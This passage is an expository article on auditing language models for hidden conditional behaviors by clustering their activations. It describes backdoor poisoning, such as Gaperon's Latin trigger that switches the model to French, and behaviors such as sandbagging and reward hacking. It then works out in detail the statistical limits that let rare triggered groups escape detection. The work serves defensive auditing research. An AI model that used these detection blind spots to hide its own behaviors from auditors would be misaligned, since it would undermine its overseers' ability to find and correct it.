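# Can unsupervised clustering of activations find an unknown number of hidden conditional behaviors?

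## Hidden behaviors as groups of activations

Unsupervised clustering of activations is a proposed way to find things that an AI model does only in circumstances its auditors have not thought of. The auditor runs the model on many inputs, records the activations (the numbers the model computes internally) for each one, and uses a statistical procedure to group the records by similarity. If the model processes a few inputs in an unusual way, those inputs may end up in a group of their own, and the auditor can read them to see what they have in common. The auditor does not need to know beforehand what the unusual behavior is, what triggers it, or how many such behaviors the model has. Whether the procedure succeeds depends partly on statistics and partly on how neural networks represent their inputs.

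A hidden conditional behavior is something a model does only when an input meets a condition, called the trigger, that the auditor does not know. The trigger may be a phrase, a topic, a type of user or a point reached late in a conversation. A behavior of this kind that someone deliberately puts into a model is a backdoor, usually created by adding doctored documents to the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 such documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent.

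Other hidden behaviors arise without anyone deliberately creating them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses two in widely available models. Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent emotional distress, but only after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes reports having run code it never ran. The fabricated code runs had been found only through a large automated search over prompts, and they did not appear on the paper's own test prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) adds three examples: sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on evaluations), censorship of particular topics, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

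### A language model with a planted trigger

The Gaperon models, a family of French-English language models, contain a harmless backdoor that illustrates these terms. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, mixed 25,600 doctored texts into the training data. Each text began in natural English, followed by a fixed sequence of three Latin words, and then continued in French. Another 25,600 texts paired a different Latin sequence with German. Each doctored text appeared once in training, among trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). After training, the researchers added these Latin triggers to 1,000 new English documents. The 8-billion-parameter version switched to French in 98.9% of cases and to German in 98.3%.

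Here the Latin sequence is the trigger, the switch of language is the hidden behavior, and any prompt that contains the sequence is a triggered input. The model learned a somewhat looser trigger than the one its makers planted. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) rearranged the three words of the French trigger and found that five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time. An auditor who didn't know the Latin words would still have almost no chance of typing them.

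### From prompts to points

Gaperon-8B passes a prompt through 32 layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. An activation is this list at one layer and one position. Since a prompt has many tokens, the auditor must pick a position, usually the last token, which is the only one where the model can draw on the whole prompt. Once the layer and position are fixed, each prompt becomes a single point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The choice of layer matters because, in Gaperon-8B, the information that the trigger is present reaches the last position only over layers 3 to 7. Kulumba and colleagues showed this by swapping activations between runs with and without an intact trigger.

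The running example is an invented audit. The auditor has a set of 100,000 prompts, called the audit pool, and records a 4,096-dimensional activation for each. Unknown to the auditor, the model has three hidden behaviors. The first is triggered by 1,000 of the prompts, the second by 100 and the third by 10. No prompt triggers more than one behavior, so the remaining 98,890 are ordinary. A group's mixing weight is its share of the pool, so the hidden behaviors have mixing weights of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

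Two summaries of such a cloud of points recur in nearly every method. Write xᵢ for the activation of prompt i and n for the number of prompts. The mean is the center of the cloud,

m = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ,

and the covariance describes its spread,

S = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ.

The covariance S is a square table with 4,096 rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. For any direction v of length one, vᵀSv is the variance of the points along v. Even though the table is symmetric, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate.

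Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, gave the original reason to expect triggered inputs to form a group in this space, for image classifiers. A backdoored network gives the same label to a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker on it, but it computes that label differently in each case, and the difference ought to be visible in the activations. For a language model, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) includes a two-dimensional plot of last-token activations at the final layer, in which the triggered prompts lie in clumps apart from the normal ones. The plot is only suggestive, because the technique behind it, t-SNE, does not preserve distances faithfully, and because the researchers colored the triggered prompts red using labels that an auditor would not have.

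### Clustering, outlier scores and probes

Clustering sorts objects into groups whose members are more like each other than like members of other groups. Kapp-Joswig and Keller (2022), in *Clustering*, stress that clustering, unlike classification, starts without labels and creates them itself. They also warn that a clustering method always imposes the kind of structure it was built to produce, whether or not the data already had it. This warning applies to any use an auditor makes of the clusters.

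The best-known method is k-means. The user chooses a number of groups K, and the aim is to split the points into groups C₁, …, C_K so as to minimize the total squared distance from each point to the mean of its own group,

Σₖ Σ_{i in Cₖ} ‖xᵢ − mₖ‖².

Finding the best split exactly is computationally hard, so in practice people use Lloyd's algorithm. It starts from an initial split, assigns every point to the nearest group mean, recomputes each mean from the points assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The split it stops at may not be the best one. Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, prove that with very noisy data and far more dimensions than points, nearly every split is a stopping point, so the algorithm returns its starting split even where other methods recover the groups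 easily. Their proof requires the number of dimensions to exceed roughly the cube of the number of points. The running example, with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 points, is far below that threshold, but the result still shows that a failed clustering run does not prove the absence of groups.

A Gaussian mixture model makes the assumptions about the groups explicit. It treats the data as draws from several normal distributions, called components, so that the density of points at x is

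p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; mₖ, Sₖ),

where πₖ is the mixing weight of component k, mₖ its mean and Sₖ its covariance. Fitting the model means estimating all of these at once. A component belongs to the model of how the data arose. A cluster is whatever group of points an algorithm returns, and it may or may not match a component, let alone a behavior.

Outlier detection answers a different question. It gives each point a score for how far it departs from the rest, commonly the Mahalanobis distance

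D(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)),

which measures distance from the mean in units of the spread along each direction. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, for instance, estimate m and S from a trusted set, meaning inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, and score new inputs against it.

The usual measure for such scores is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (*LxCIM*, 2025). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when positives are rare. Suppose the ten prompts of the rarest behavior all score above exactly 99% of the 98,890 ordinary prompts. The AUROC is then 0.99, but about 989 ordinary prompts still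 rank above them on the auditor's list.

Scoring points one at a time can also miss anomalies that clustering might catch. *Towards a Unified Framework of Clustering-based Anomaly Detection* (2024) illustrates this with a toy data set of three broad groups of 300 points and a tight group of 30 anomalies. Once the fitted model has a center for the tight group, each anomaly lies close to a center and looks normal. The anomalies can be identified by the size of their group, which is a property of the 30 points together. The paper does not suggest that real data often look like this, but activations from a hidden behavior with a consistent internal signature might. Clustering is of little use, however, when a pool contains only one triggered prompt.

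A supervised probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on activations with known labels. Probes can work with very few examples of the behavior they are meant to detect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on as few as one to ten such examples, alongside hundreds or thousands of normal ones. But an auditor who does not know what the behavior is has no examples of it. Anthropic showed in 2024 that generic examples can sometimes replace these, using contrasting answers to questions such as whether the model is doing something dangerous. The auditor then does not need to know the trigger, but still has to guess what kind of behavior to look for.

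A probe based on a reasonable guess about a hidden behavior can fail to detect it. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English at every layer of Gaperon-8B and applied them to prompts containing the trigger that switches the model to French. Through most of the middle and later layers, the probes gave a probability of French near zero, but corrupting the last position at any of those layers prevented the switch. The last position therefore carried the signal in a form that the French probes did not detect.

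### What the auditor holds

Some auditors have access to the training set that may have been poisoned. They therefore have any poisoned examples and need to separate them from the clean ones. Chen and colleagues addressed this case by clustering the activations of training examples within each class.

More often, the auditor has only the finished model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, explains that the program focused on this setting because organizations commonly get models from vendors or open repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained. The auditor must then build an audit pool without knowing what it should contain.

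Someone with Gaperon's training data has 25,600 triggered texts for the French backdoor alone, whereas someone with only the model and a pool of everyday English prompts would probably have none. Such a pool is much more likely to trigger, by chance, a behavior that responds to a broad topic or a common type of user. In the running example, the auditor has only the finished model and a pool of prompts, but 1,110 of those prompts are triggered, which is more than an auditor could usually expect.

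### The argument in five premises

The argument that clustering would let an auditor find an unknown number of hidden behaviors in a finished model rests on five premises.

1. The audit pool contains enough triggered inputs for each hidden behavior.
2. The activations of those inputs are separated enough from the others, given how few of them there are.
3. The auditor can estimate the number of groups from the data.
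4. The clusters correspond to behaviors.
5. The auditor can tell the clusters that come from hidden behaviors from those that come from ordinary variation.

The premise about separation concerns the distance between two group means, measured in standard deviations of the spread within the groups. The findings of Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggest that this separation can't be taken for granted for backdoors. They identified the ten attention heads (the parts of a network that carry information between token positions) that matter most for a Gaperon trigger, and the ten that matter most for producing the same language ordinarily. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model and the language, far more than chance would produce. They infer that methods that look for unusual activations may miss such triggers.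 This does not necessarily follow, because the same heads can write quite different values on triggered and ordinary prompts, but the overlap is a reason to measure separation in each model.

Fit alone cannot determine the number of groups. In k-means, the lowest achievable total distance never rises as K grows, and it reaches zero once every point has its own cluster. In the running example, ordinary prompts differ in language, subject and format and may form dozens of groups of their own, so the right number is not simply four, with one group for each hidden behavior and one for everything else. An auditor who asks for too many clusters may still get one that consists mostly of triggered prompts, but can no longer infer the number of behaviors from the number of clusters.

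That count also assumes one cluster per behavior, which can be wrong. A trigger that works on both recipes and computer code might produce two clusters, one near the other recipes and one near the other code. Separate behaviors might also share a cluster. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that backdoors newly planted in an already backdoored model tended to gather near the original one at the final layer, even when the triggers and outputs differed.

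The auditor still has to judge whether a small, well-separated cluster reflects a hidden behavior, because a few dozen prompts in Korean or requests for sonnets may well form a similar cluster. Reading the prompts settles the easy cases. Other cases have no clear answer, because models also learn vulnerabilities from accidental regularities in their training data, such as cows always appearing on grass. Reese and colleagues call these vulnerabilities natural trojans and note that an attacker may be able to exploit them just like planted ones.

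## How far apart Gaussian groups must be to be recovered

The separation an auditor needs depends on the task. Statisticians have worked this out most fully for Gaussian groups. In a pool of 100,000 points, an auditor can detect that a group of 100 exists at a separation of less than 3, but needs nearly 10 to label every point correctly. These figures come from models much simpler than any real activations, so they describe a favorable case.

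### The mixture density and the EM algorithm

A Gaussian mixture model describes each point as the result of two random steps. Chance picks component k with probability πₖ, then draws a point from that component's normal distribution. In d dimensions, a normal distribution with mean m and covariance S has the density

N(x; m, S) = (2π)^(−d/2) det(S)^(−1/2) exp(−½ (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)).

Here π without a subscript is the circle constant, and the exponent is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to m. The density of the whole pool, p(x), is the weighted sum of the components' densities. To fit the model, the auditor looks for the weights, means and covariances that maximize the log-likelihood,

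L = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ).

The fitted groups are meaningful only if the density determines them, a property called identifiability. Finite Gaussian mixtures are identifiable up to the order of their components, as Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Geometry of Separation in Finite Gaussian Mixtures*. The components must be distinct, because if two coincide, any division of their combined weight gives the same density. Identifiability also assumes that the density is known exactly, which would require an infinite sample. With a finite sample, quite different sets of groups can be almost impossible to tell apart.

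The standard fitting method is expectation-maximization, or EM. It starts from a guess at all the parameters and repeats two steps.

1. The E-step computes, for every point i and component k, the probability that the point came from that component if the current guess is right: rᵢₖ = πₖ N(xᵢ; mₖ, Sₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(xᵢ; mⱼ, Sⱼ).
2. The M-step treats these probabilities as fractional memberships and re-estimates each component from its members. With nₖ = Σᵢ rᵢₖ, the new values are πₖ = nₖ/n, mₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ rᵢₖ xᵢ and Sₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ rᵢₖ (xᵢ − mₖ)(xᵢ − mₖ)ᵀ.

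In soft clustering, a point halfway between two groups of equal weight and spread counts half toward each mean, whereas a hard clustering method such as Lloyd's algorithm for k-means assigns the whole point to one group. Chen and Yang (2020) describe this contrast in *Cutoff for exact recovery of Gaussian mixture models*.

EM never lowers the log-likelihood from one round to the next, but it can still converge to a poor solution. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, proved that this can happen even with equally weighted, well-separated round groups and unlimited data. In their example, two true groups are fairly near each other and a third is far away. EM can end with one fitted center between the two neighbors and two in the distant group, and no small adjustment improves the fit. They also showed that for some mixtures of M groups,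 EM started from M randomly chosen data points reaches a bad solution with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as M grows, so restarting a few times and keeping the best fit is not enough for these mixtures when M is large.

Random starts work less well when groups are rare. Suppose the auditor in the running example fits 50 components and starts them at 50 random prompts. The chance that at least one of them triggers the most common hidden behavior is about 39%. For the behavior with 100 prompts it is 5%, and for the one with ten it is 0.5%. A component that starts elsewhere may still move to the rare group, but this isn't guaranteed.

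*Statistical Convergence of the EM Algorithm on Gaussian Mixture Models* (2018) proves that EM reaches the best solution, whatever the mixing weights, if it starts near the true centers and the separation is at least of order √min(k, d), where k is the number of components and d is the dimension. An auditor does not know the true centers. Jin and colleagues describe a remedy by Dasgupta and Schulman, which is to start with more centers than necessary and prune the extras. Its guarantee requires a separation of order d^(1/4), which is 8 in 4,096 dimensions before any constant factor. For two groups, *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality* (2019) shows that a random start suffices, but it leaves open the case an auditor faces, in which the weights are unequal and unknown.

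### Detecting that a group exists

If the auditor knew the direction in which a trigger shifts activations, they could reduce each prompt to a single number, its position along that direction. Suppose these positions are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for ordinary prompts and mean Δ for triggered prompts. Detection means deciding whether any triggered prompts are present.

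Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyzed a test for whether a sample contains a small share of shifted points. For each of many thresholds, the test counts the points beyond the threshold, subtracts the number expected if all points were ordinary, and divides by the standard deviation the count would have in that case. The test statistic is the largest result. For a sample of n points, they write the share of shifted points as n^(−β) and the shift as √(2r log n). For β between ½ and ¾, detection succeeds in large samples if r exceeds β − ½, and no method succeeds if r is smaller. For β between ¾ and 1, the boundary for r is (1 − √(1 − β))².

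In the running example, the behavior with 100 triggered prompts has β = 0.6 and a boundary at a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations. The behavior with ten has β = 0.8 and a boundary at about 2.7. These boundaries are limits for very large samples, and 100,000 points are too few to get close to them. At a shift of 1.5, about seven of the 100 triggered prompts would lie beyond 3 standard deviations, alongside some 133 ordinary ones. Most of the time, chance alone moves the ordinary count more than seven away from its average. At a shift of 3, the group of 100 is obvious because about 16 triggered prompts lie beyond 4 standard deviations, compared with an expected three ordinary ones.

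Detecting that a group exists does not reveal which points belong to it. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) simulates data sets of a million numbers, 1,000 of them shifted by 2 standard deviations, and the test statistic clearly distinguishes these from unshifted data sets. Beyond 4 standard deviations, such a data set contains about 32 ordinary points and 23 shifted ones. That total of 55 is far too many to be due to chance, but nobody can tell which 23 are shifted, and the other 977 shifted points lie deeper among the ordinary ones.

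The test also requires knowing the exact distribution of ordinary points. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) stresses that earlier work on the problem makes this assumption. An auditor could estimate the distribution from a trusted set, but the test relies on the far tail, where a trusted set has few points.

### Estimating the means

With enough data, an algorithm can estimate the means of groups that overlap almost completely. *Toward Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Arbitrary Separation* (Belkin and Sinha, 2009) proves this for any fixed number k of round Gaussians with equal variance. Its algorithm projects the data onto k dimensions, estimates the density there, and searches a grid of candidate means and weights for the mixture that fits best. The computation required grows faster than exponentially in k. Even with the means known, one could not reliably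 tell which of two overlapping groups a given point came from.

Regev and Vijayaraghavan (2017), in *On Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians*, found that if the number of samples may grow only polynomially with k, a separation of order √log k is both necessary and sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they constructed pairs of mixtures whose means differ substantially but whose averages, variances and higher moments nearly agree, so polynomially many samples are not enough to tell them apart. To show that it is sufficient, they gave an algorithm that finds rough estimates of the means and then refines them by solving a system of equations. The basic theorem assumes that the groups have equal weights and equal, spherical spreads. Finding the rough estimates takes time exponential in k, so the result shows more about how much information the samples contain than about what an auditor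 could compute.

The √log k comes from the number of wrong centers. The chance that noise carries a point past the halfway mark toward one particular wrong center falls roughly like exp(−Δ²/8). With k − 1 wrong centers, the total risk stays small only if Δ² grows in proportion to log k. This growth is slow, since going from 50 groups to 5,000 raises √log k from about 2.0 to 2.9.

Li and Liu (2021), in *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time*, gave an algorithm that is fast in theory and needs only slightly more separation. It takes two points and subtracts one from the other. If both came from the same group, the difference has mean zero; otherwise its mean is at least Δ long. The algorithm tells these cases apart using high-order moments, which it computes without writing them out in full. For round Gaussians of equal spread, the required separation is

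Δ ≥ (log(k/w_min))^(½ + c),

where w_min is a lower bound on the smallest mixing weight and c is any positive constant. The algorithm recovers the means, the weights and the membership of each point. It does not need the true number of groups, only an upper bound, and 1/w_min will serve.

This is the most encouraging of the theorems for an auditor who does not know how many hidden behaviors exist. With 50 groups and a smallest weight of 0.01%, √log(k/w_min) is about 3.6. But the number of samples required grows as a power of dk/w_min, multiplied by further factors for accuracy, and the power rises as c shrinks. In the running example dk/w_min is about two billion, so the theorem gives no assurance for a pool of 100,000. The smallest separation that a fast procedure can handle is still an open question, and *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension* (2026) calls it the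 overarching question in the literature.

Maximum likelihood, the criterion that EM tries to optimize, now has guarantees that show the effect of separation and weight directly. Nguyen and colleagues assume Gaussian groups with a known, shared covariance. When the number of groups is known and all k of them lie in one tight bunch, the error of the best fit is at most a constant times

√(d log n / n) / (w_min Δ^(2k − 1)).

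Halving the separation therefore multiplies the bound by 8 for two groups and by 128 for four. If the groups form several bunches that are far apart, the exponent depends only on the size of the largest bunch. A hidden behavior whose activations lie close to many ordinary groups is thus much harder to estimate than one with a single near neighbor.

If the auditor fits too many components, the error shrinks only like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), and the bound no longer depends on w_min. This does not make rare groups easy to find, because Nguyen and colleagues measure error by how far one must move the fitted weights to match the true ones, which counts each group in proportion to its size. By the measure they use when the number of groups is known, a fit that misses a group of weight 0.1% at a separation of 6 has an error of 0.006. In the running example, the factor √(d log n / n) alone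 is about 0.69, so unless the unspecified constant is tiny, the bound allows the fit to miss the group.

### Assigning every point

Assigning every point correctly requires the most separation, because the single most extreme point must still lie on the right side of the boundary. Ndaoud (2018), in *Sharp optimal recovery in the two component Gaussian mixture model*, found the exact threshold for two round groups whose centers lie at equal distances on either side of the origin. Measured from center to center in standard deviations, it is

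Δ = 2 √[(1 + √(1 + 2d/(n log n))) log n].

Perfect recovery succeeds with high probability when the separation is somewhat above this value, and no method achieves it when the separation is somewhat below. For 100,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is about 9.6. Nearly all of it comes from log n, because the largest of 100,000 noise values is typically between 4 and 5 standard deviations, and each group's center must be farther than that from the boundary between the groups. The dimension adds less than 0.01, since it begins to matter only when d approaches n log n, which is about 1.15 million here. Ndaoud's procedure gets its first guess from an eigenvector and improves it with a variant of Lloyd's algorithm.

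Chen and Yang extended the threshold to several groups of equal size and known spread. Ten such groups would also need a separation of about 9.6. Their method solves an optimization problem over a table with one entry for every pair of points, which would be ten billion entries for this pool.

Hidden behaviors are unlikely to form groups of equal size. In a simulation with three groups, *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026) kept the separation at the value sufficient for equal-sized groups while making the sizes increasingly unequal. When the sizes were most unequal, the paper's method recovered all the labels in fewer than half the runs.

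### A group of 100 among 100,000

Someone will read the prompts in a cluster, so a cluster of mostly triggered prompts would be enough for an auditor, even if some labels are wrong. At a separation of 6, the behavior with 100 triggered prompts forms a group that most people would call clearly distinct from the ordinary prompts. If we ignore the other two behaviors, a boundary midway between these groups lies 3 standard deviations from each mean, and noise carries 0.135% of ordinary prompts across it, or about 135 in every 100,000. The resulting cluster contains more ordinary prompts than triggered ones, even though the boundary classifies 99.87% of each group correctly.

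A mixture model can do better because it uses the groups' weights. It puts the boundary where a point is equally likely to have come from either group, which is Δ/2 + log(π₁/π₂)/Δ from the ordinary mean. Here π₁ and π₂ are the weights of the ordinary and rare groups. With about 989 ordinary prompts for every triggered one and a separation of 6, the boundary moves from 3 to 4.15. The table gives the expected contents of the rare cluster under both rules, assuming the auditor knows the means, spreads and weights exactly.

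| Separation | Midpoint: ordinary prompts | Midpoint: triggered prompts | Weighted boundary: ordinary prompts | Weighted boundary: triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,250 | 98 | 10 | 61 |
| 6 | 133 | 100 | 2 | 97 |
| 8 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At a separation of 6, the data allow a nearly pure cluster, and even at 4 an auditor could find most of the triggered prompts. The midpoint rule, which k-means uses, spoils the result. K-means then makes it worse by moving the boundary away from the midpoint of the true means. Starting from those means, its rare cluster takes in 133 ordinary prompts, which pull the cluster's mean from 6 down to about 4.4. The boundary then moves to 2.2 and admits about 1,300 ordinary prompts. After a few more rounds, k-means is cutting the ordinary group in two.

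The usual measure, average error, would hide this failure. Labeling every prompt as ordinary produces 100 mistakes, fewer than the midpoint boundary produces at a separation of 6. Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering* that the average error can be small even when a minority cluster is lost entirely. They also report the error rate of the worst-recovered cluster, which is the more relevant figure for an audit.

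### Covariances in 4,096 dimensions

The table assumes that the auditor knows the parameters, but in 4,096 dimensions there are too many to estimate without constraints. A full covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2, or about 8.4 million, distinct entries. Estimating one for each of 50 components would take about 420 million parameters, more than the 410 million numbers in the data set of 100,000 activations.

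A group with fewer points than dimensions has a singular estimated covariance, so its normal density has no finite value. A hundred points, for example, span at most 99 dimensions around their mean and have zero variance in all the others. Even the behavior with 1,000 triggered prompts has fewer points than dimensions. Maximizing the likelihood then favors a component that contains only one prompt, because the component can center on that prompt and shrink its spread toward zero, which raises the density there without limit. Jin and colleagues note that such solutions of infinite likelihood exist whenever the model estimates spreads as well as means.

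One remedy is to restrict the shape of the components. A diagonal covariance has 4,096 parameters, and a spherical one has a single parameter. All components can also share one full covariance, so that its 8.4 million entries are estimated from all the data. Adding a small constant to every variance prevents components from collapsing onto single points. Each restriction adds an assumption, though. For instance, a diagonal covariance treats the coordinates as uncorrelated within each group.

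The alternative is to project the activations onto fewer dimensions first. In 50 dimensions, a full covariance has 1,275 entries, which 1,000 triggered prompts are enough to estimate roughly. With 100 prompts, the shape of the covariance would still have to be restricted, and 10 prompts cannot span 50 dimensions. Projection also makes the means easier to estimate. The average of 100 points in 4,096 dimensions typically misses the true mean by √(4,096/100), or 6.4 standard deviations, which is more than the separation in the example. In 50 dimensions, the error is about 0.7 standard deviations. Projection helps only if it keeps the direction that separates the triggered prompts from the rest. Projecting onto the directions of largest variance may discard that direction when the triggered group is rare.

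### Where activations depart from the theory

Most of these theorems assume independent points, Gaussian noise, equal spread in every direction and a minimum distance between every pair of means. Jin and colleagues remark that nobody expects real data to follow such a model exactly. Activations probably violate all four assumptions, and each violation would have different consequences.

A linear transformation can partly correct for unequal spread across directions. If all groups share a covariance S, multiplying every activation by S^(−1/2) makes the groups round, and the distance between their means becomes the Mahalanobis distance. But activations from prompts that trigger a hidden behavior are unlikely to have the same covariance as those from ordinary prompts. If the trigger is a narrow topic, they will vary less than activations from a pool covering every topic, and a transformation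 that makes one group round will distort the other.

The shape of the tails matters more. Li and Liu extend their method to a class of distributions that includes some with exponential tails, for which the necessary separation grows like log k instead of √log k. Suppose the ordinary prompts in the base-rate example follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, with the same standard deviation. The midpoint boundary at 3 then admits about 710 ordinary prompts instead of 133, and the weighted boundary at 4.15 admits about 140 instead of 2. The separation is still 6, but triggered prompts make up about 41% of the cluster beyond the weighted boundary, down from 98%. An auditor therefore needs to check the tails as well as the separation to show that a rare group is recoverable.

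The guarantees require a minimum distance between every pair of means, which is more than an audit needs. Some ordinary groups will overlap, such as prompts about cooking and prompts about nutrition, and the auditor doesn't need to separate them. But the overlap means the guarantees no longer apply, even if the triggered prompts lie far from everything else. Algorithms may also do better in practice than their guarantees. Regev and Vijayaraghavan cite experiments by Srebro and colleagues in which iterative methods succeeded at much smaller separations than the theory required.

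Prompts that are not independent can form groups that have nothing to do with hidden behavior. For example, if the pool comes from a few hundred templates, prompts from one template will have similar activations and may form a tight, well-separated component. A Gaussian mixture model can also split one skewed or curved group of ordinary prompts into several components, because several Gaussians fit its shape better than one.

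## What spectral methods detect in the covariance of activations

A spectral method looks for groups through the eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the data. An eigenvector of the covariance S is a direction v for which Sv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the points along v. Principal component analysis, or PCA, keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which can reduce 4,096 coordinates to a few dozen. This helps an auditor only if the hidden behaviors affect those leading eigenvectors, and rare behaviors barely affect them. In the running example, the 100 triggered prompts would have to lie about 14 standard deviations from the ordinary prompts before PCA could find their direction, even if the pool had no other structure. An auditor who already knew the direction could pick out 97 of the 100 at a separation of 6 standard deviations.

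### The covariance of a two-group mixture

Suppose that a share w of the prompts trigger a single hidden behavior. Write m₀ and Σ₀ for the mean and covariance of the ordinary activations, m₁ and Σ₁ for those of the triggered ones, and δ = m₁ − m₀ for the shift between the means. The mean of the whole pool is m₀ + wδ, so the ordinary mean is offset from it by −wδ and the triggered mean by (1 − w)δ. Each group contributes its own covariance plus the outer product of its offset with itself, in proportion to its share:

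S = (1 − w)(Σ₀ + w²δδᵀ) + w(Σ₁ + (1 − w)²δδᵀ)

= (1 − w)Σ₀ + wΣ₁ + w(1 − w)δδᵀ.

If both groups have the same covariance Σ, the covariance of the combined activations is Σ + w(1 − w)δδᵀ, where δδᵀ is the matrix with δᵢδⱼ in row i and column j. *Curse of Heterogeneity* (2018) gives this formula for the case Σ = I. The shift adds w(1 − w)‖δ‖² to the variance along δ and doesn't change the variance in directions perpendicular to it.

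For a rare group, the extra variance is close to w‖δ‖², so it shrinks in proportion to the group's share. With a noise variance of 1 in every direction and a separation of 6, two groups of equal size raise the variance along δ from 1 to 10. A hidden group with a 1% share raises it only to 1.36, one with 0.1% to 1.036, and one with 0.01% to 1.0036. A small, distant group can also produce the same covariance as a larger, nearer one. For example, 1,000 triggered prompts at a separation of 6 add about as much variance as 100 at a separation of 19.

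### PCA and similarity graphs

"Spectral clustering" can refer to two different procedures. *Optimality of Spectral Clustering in the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Löffler, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) describes it as an umbrella term whose variants differ mostly in the matrix they decompose. The simpler procedure projects the activations onto the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, which are directions in activation space, and runs k-means on the result.

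The other procedure starts from a table A of similarities between prompts, for example Aᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2h²), where h sets how close two activations must be to count as similar. It then forms the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where D is a diagonal table of the row sums of A. For any list f of one number per prompt,

fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

so the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give similar numbers to similar prompts. Running k-means on a few of these eigenvectors produces the clusters. If a group has no links to the rest of the pool, one such eigenvector is constant on the group and zero elsewhere, with an eigenvalue of exactly zero. That holds however small the group is, and analysts sometimes estimate the number of groups from the first large gap between eigenvalues.

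The graph method therefore avoids the factor w that weakens rare groups in the covariance, but it relies on distances, which are noisy in many dimensions. With independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between two prompts of the same group has a mean of 8,192 and a standard deviation of about 181. A separation of 6 adds only 36 to the average squared distance between a triggered and an ordinary prompt, so a triggered prompt's nearest neighbors would be mostly ordinary. Real activations may vary mainly in far fewer directions, which would make distances more informative. The similarity table also needs an entry for every pair of prompts, unless the auditor keeps only each prompt's nearest neighbors.

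### The smallest visible shift

PCA uses a covariance estimated from a sample, and estimation error hides small increases in variance. If the activations were pure noise with variance σ² in every direction, all the true eigenvalues would equal σ², but the sample eigenvalues would spread out. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (Sakuma and Valeau, 2026) reviews the classical result that, for n prompts in d dimensions, with d smaller than n and both large, the sample eigenvalues fill the range from σ²(1 − √(d/n))² to σ²(1 + √(d/n))². With 100,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.64σ² to 1.45σ². A hidden group that raises the variance in one direction to 1.036σ² produces no eigenvalue that stands out from this range.

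Baik and Silverstein found the exact point at which an extra source of variance becomes visible, in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. If the extra variance θ along one direction exceeds σ²√(d/n), the largest sample eigenvalue settles above the noise range, at (σ² + θ)(1 + (d/n)σ²/θ). If θ is smaller, the largest eigenvalue settles at the upper edge of the range and, as Sakuma and Valeau put it, "carries no information" about θ. Statisticians call the change the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered it for complex-valued data. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) applies the same transition to mixtures of Gaussian groups. For a single hidden group, the condition is

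w(1 − w)‖δ‖² > σ²√(d/n).

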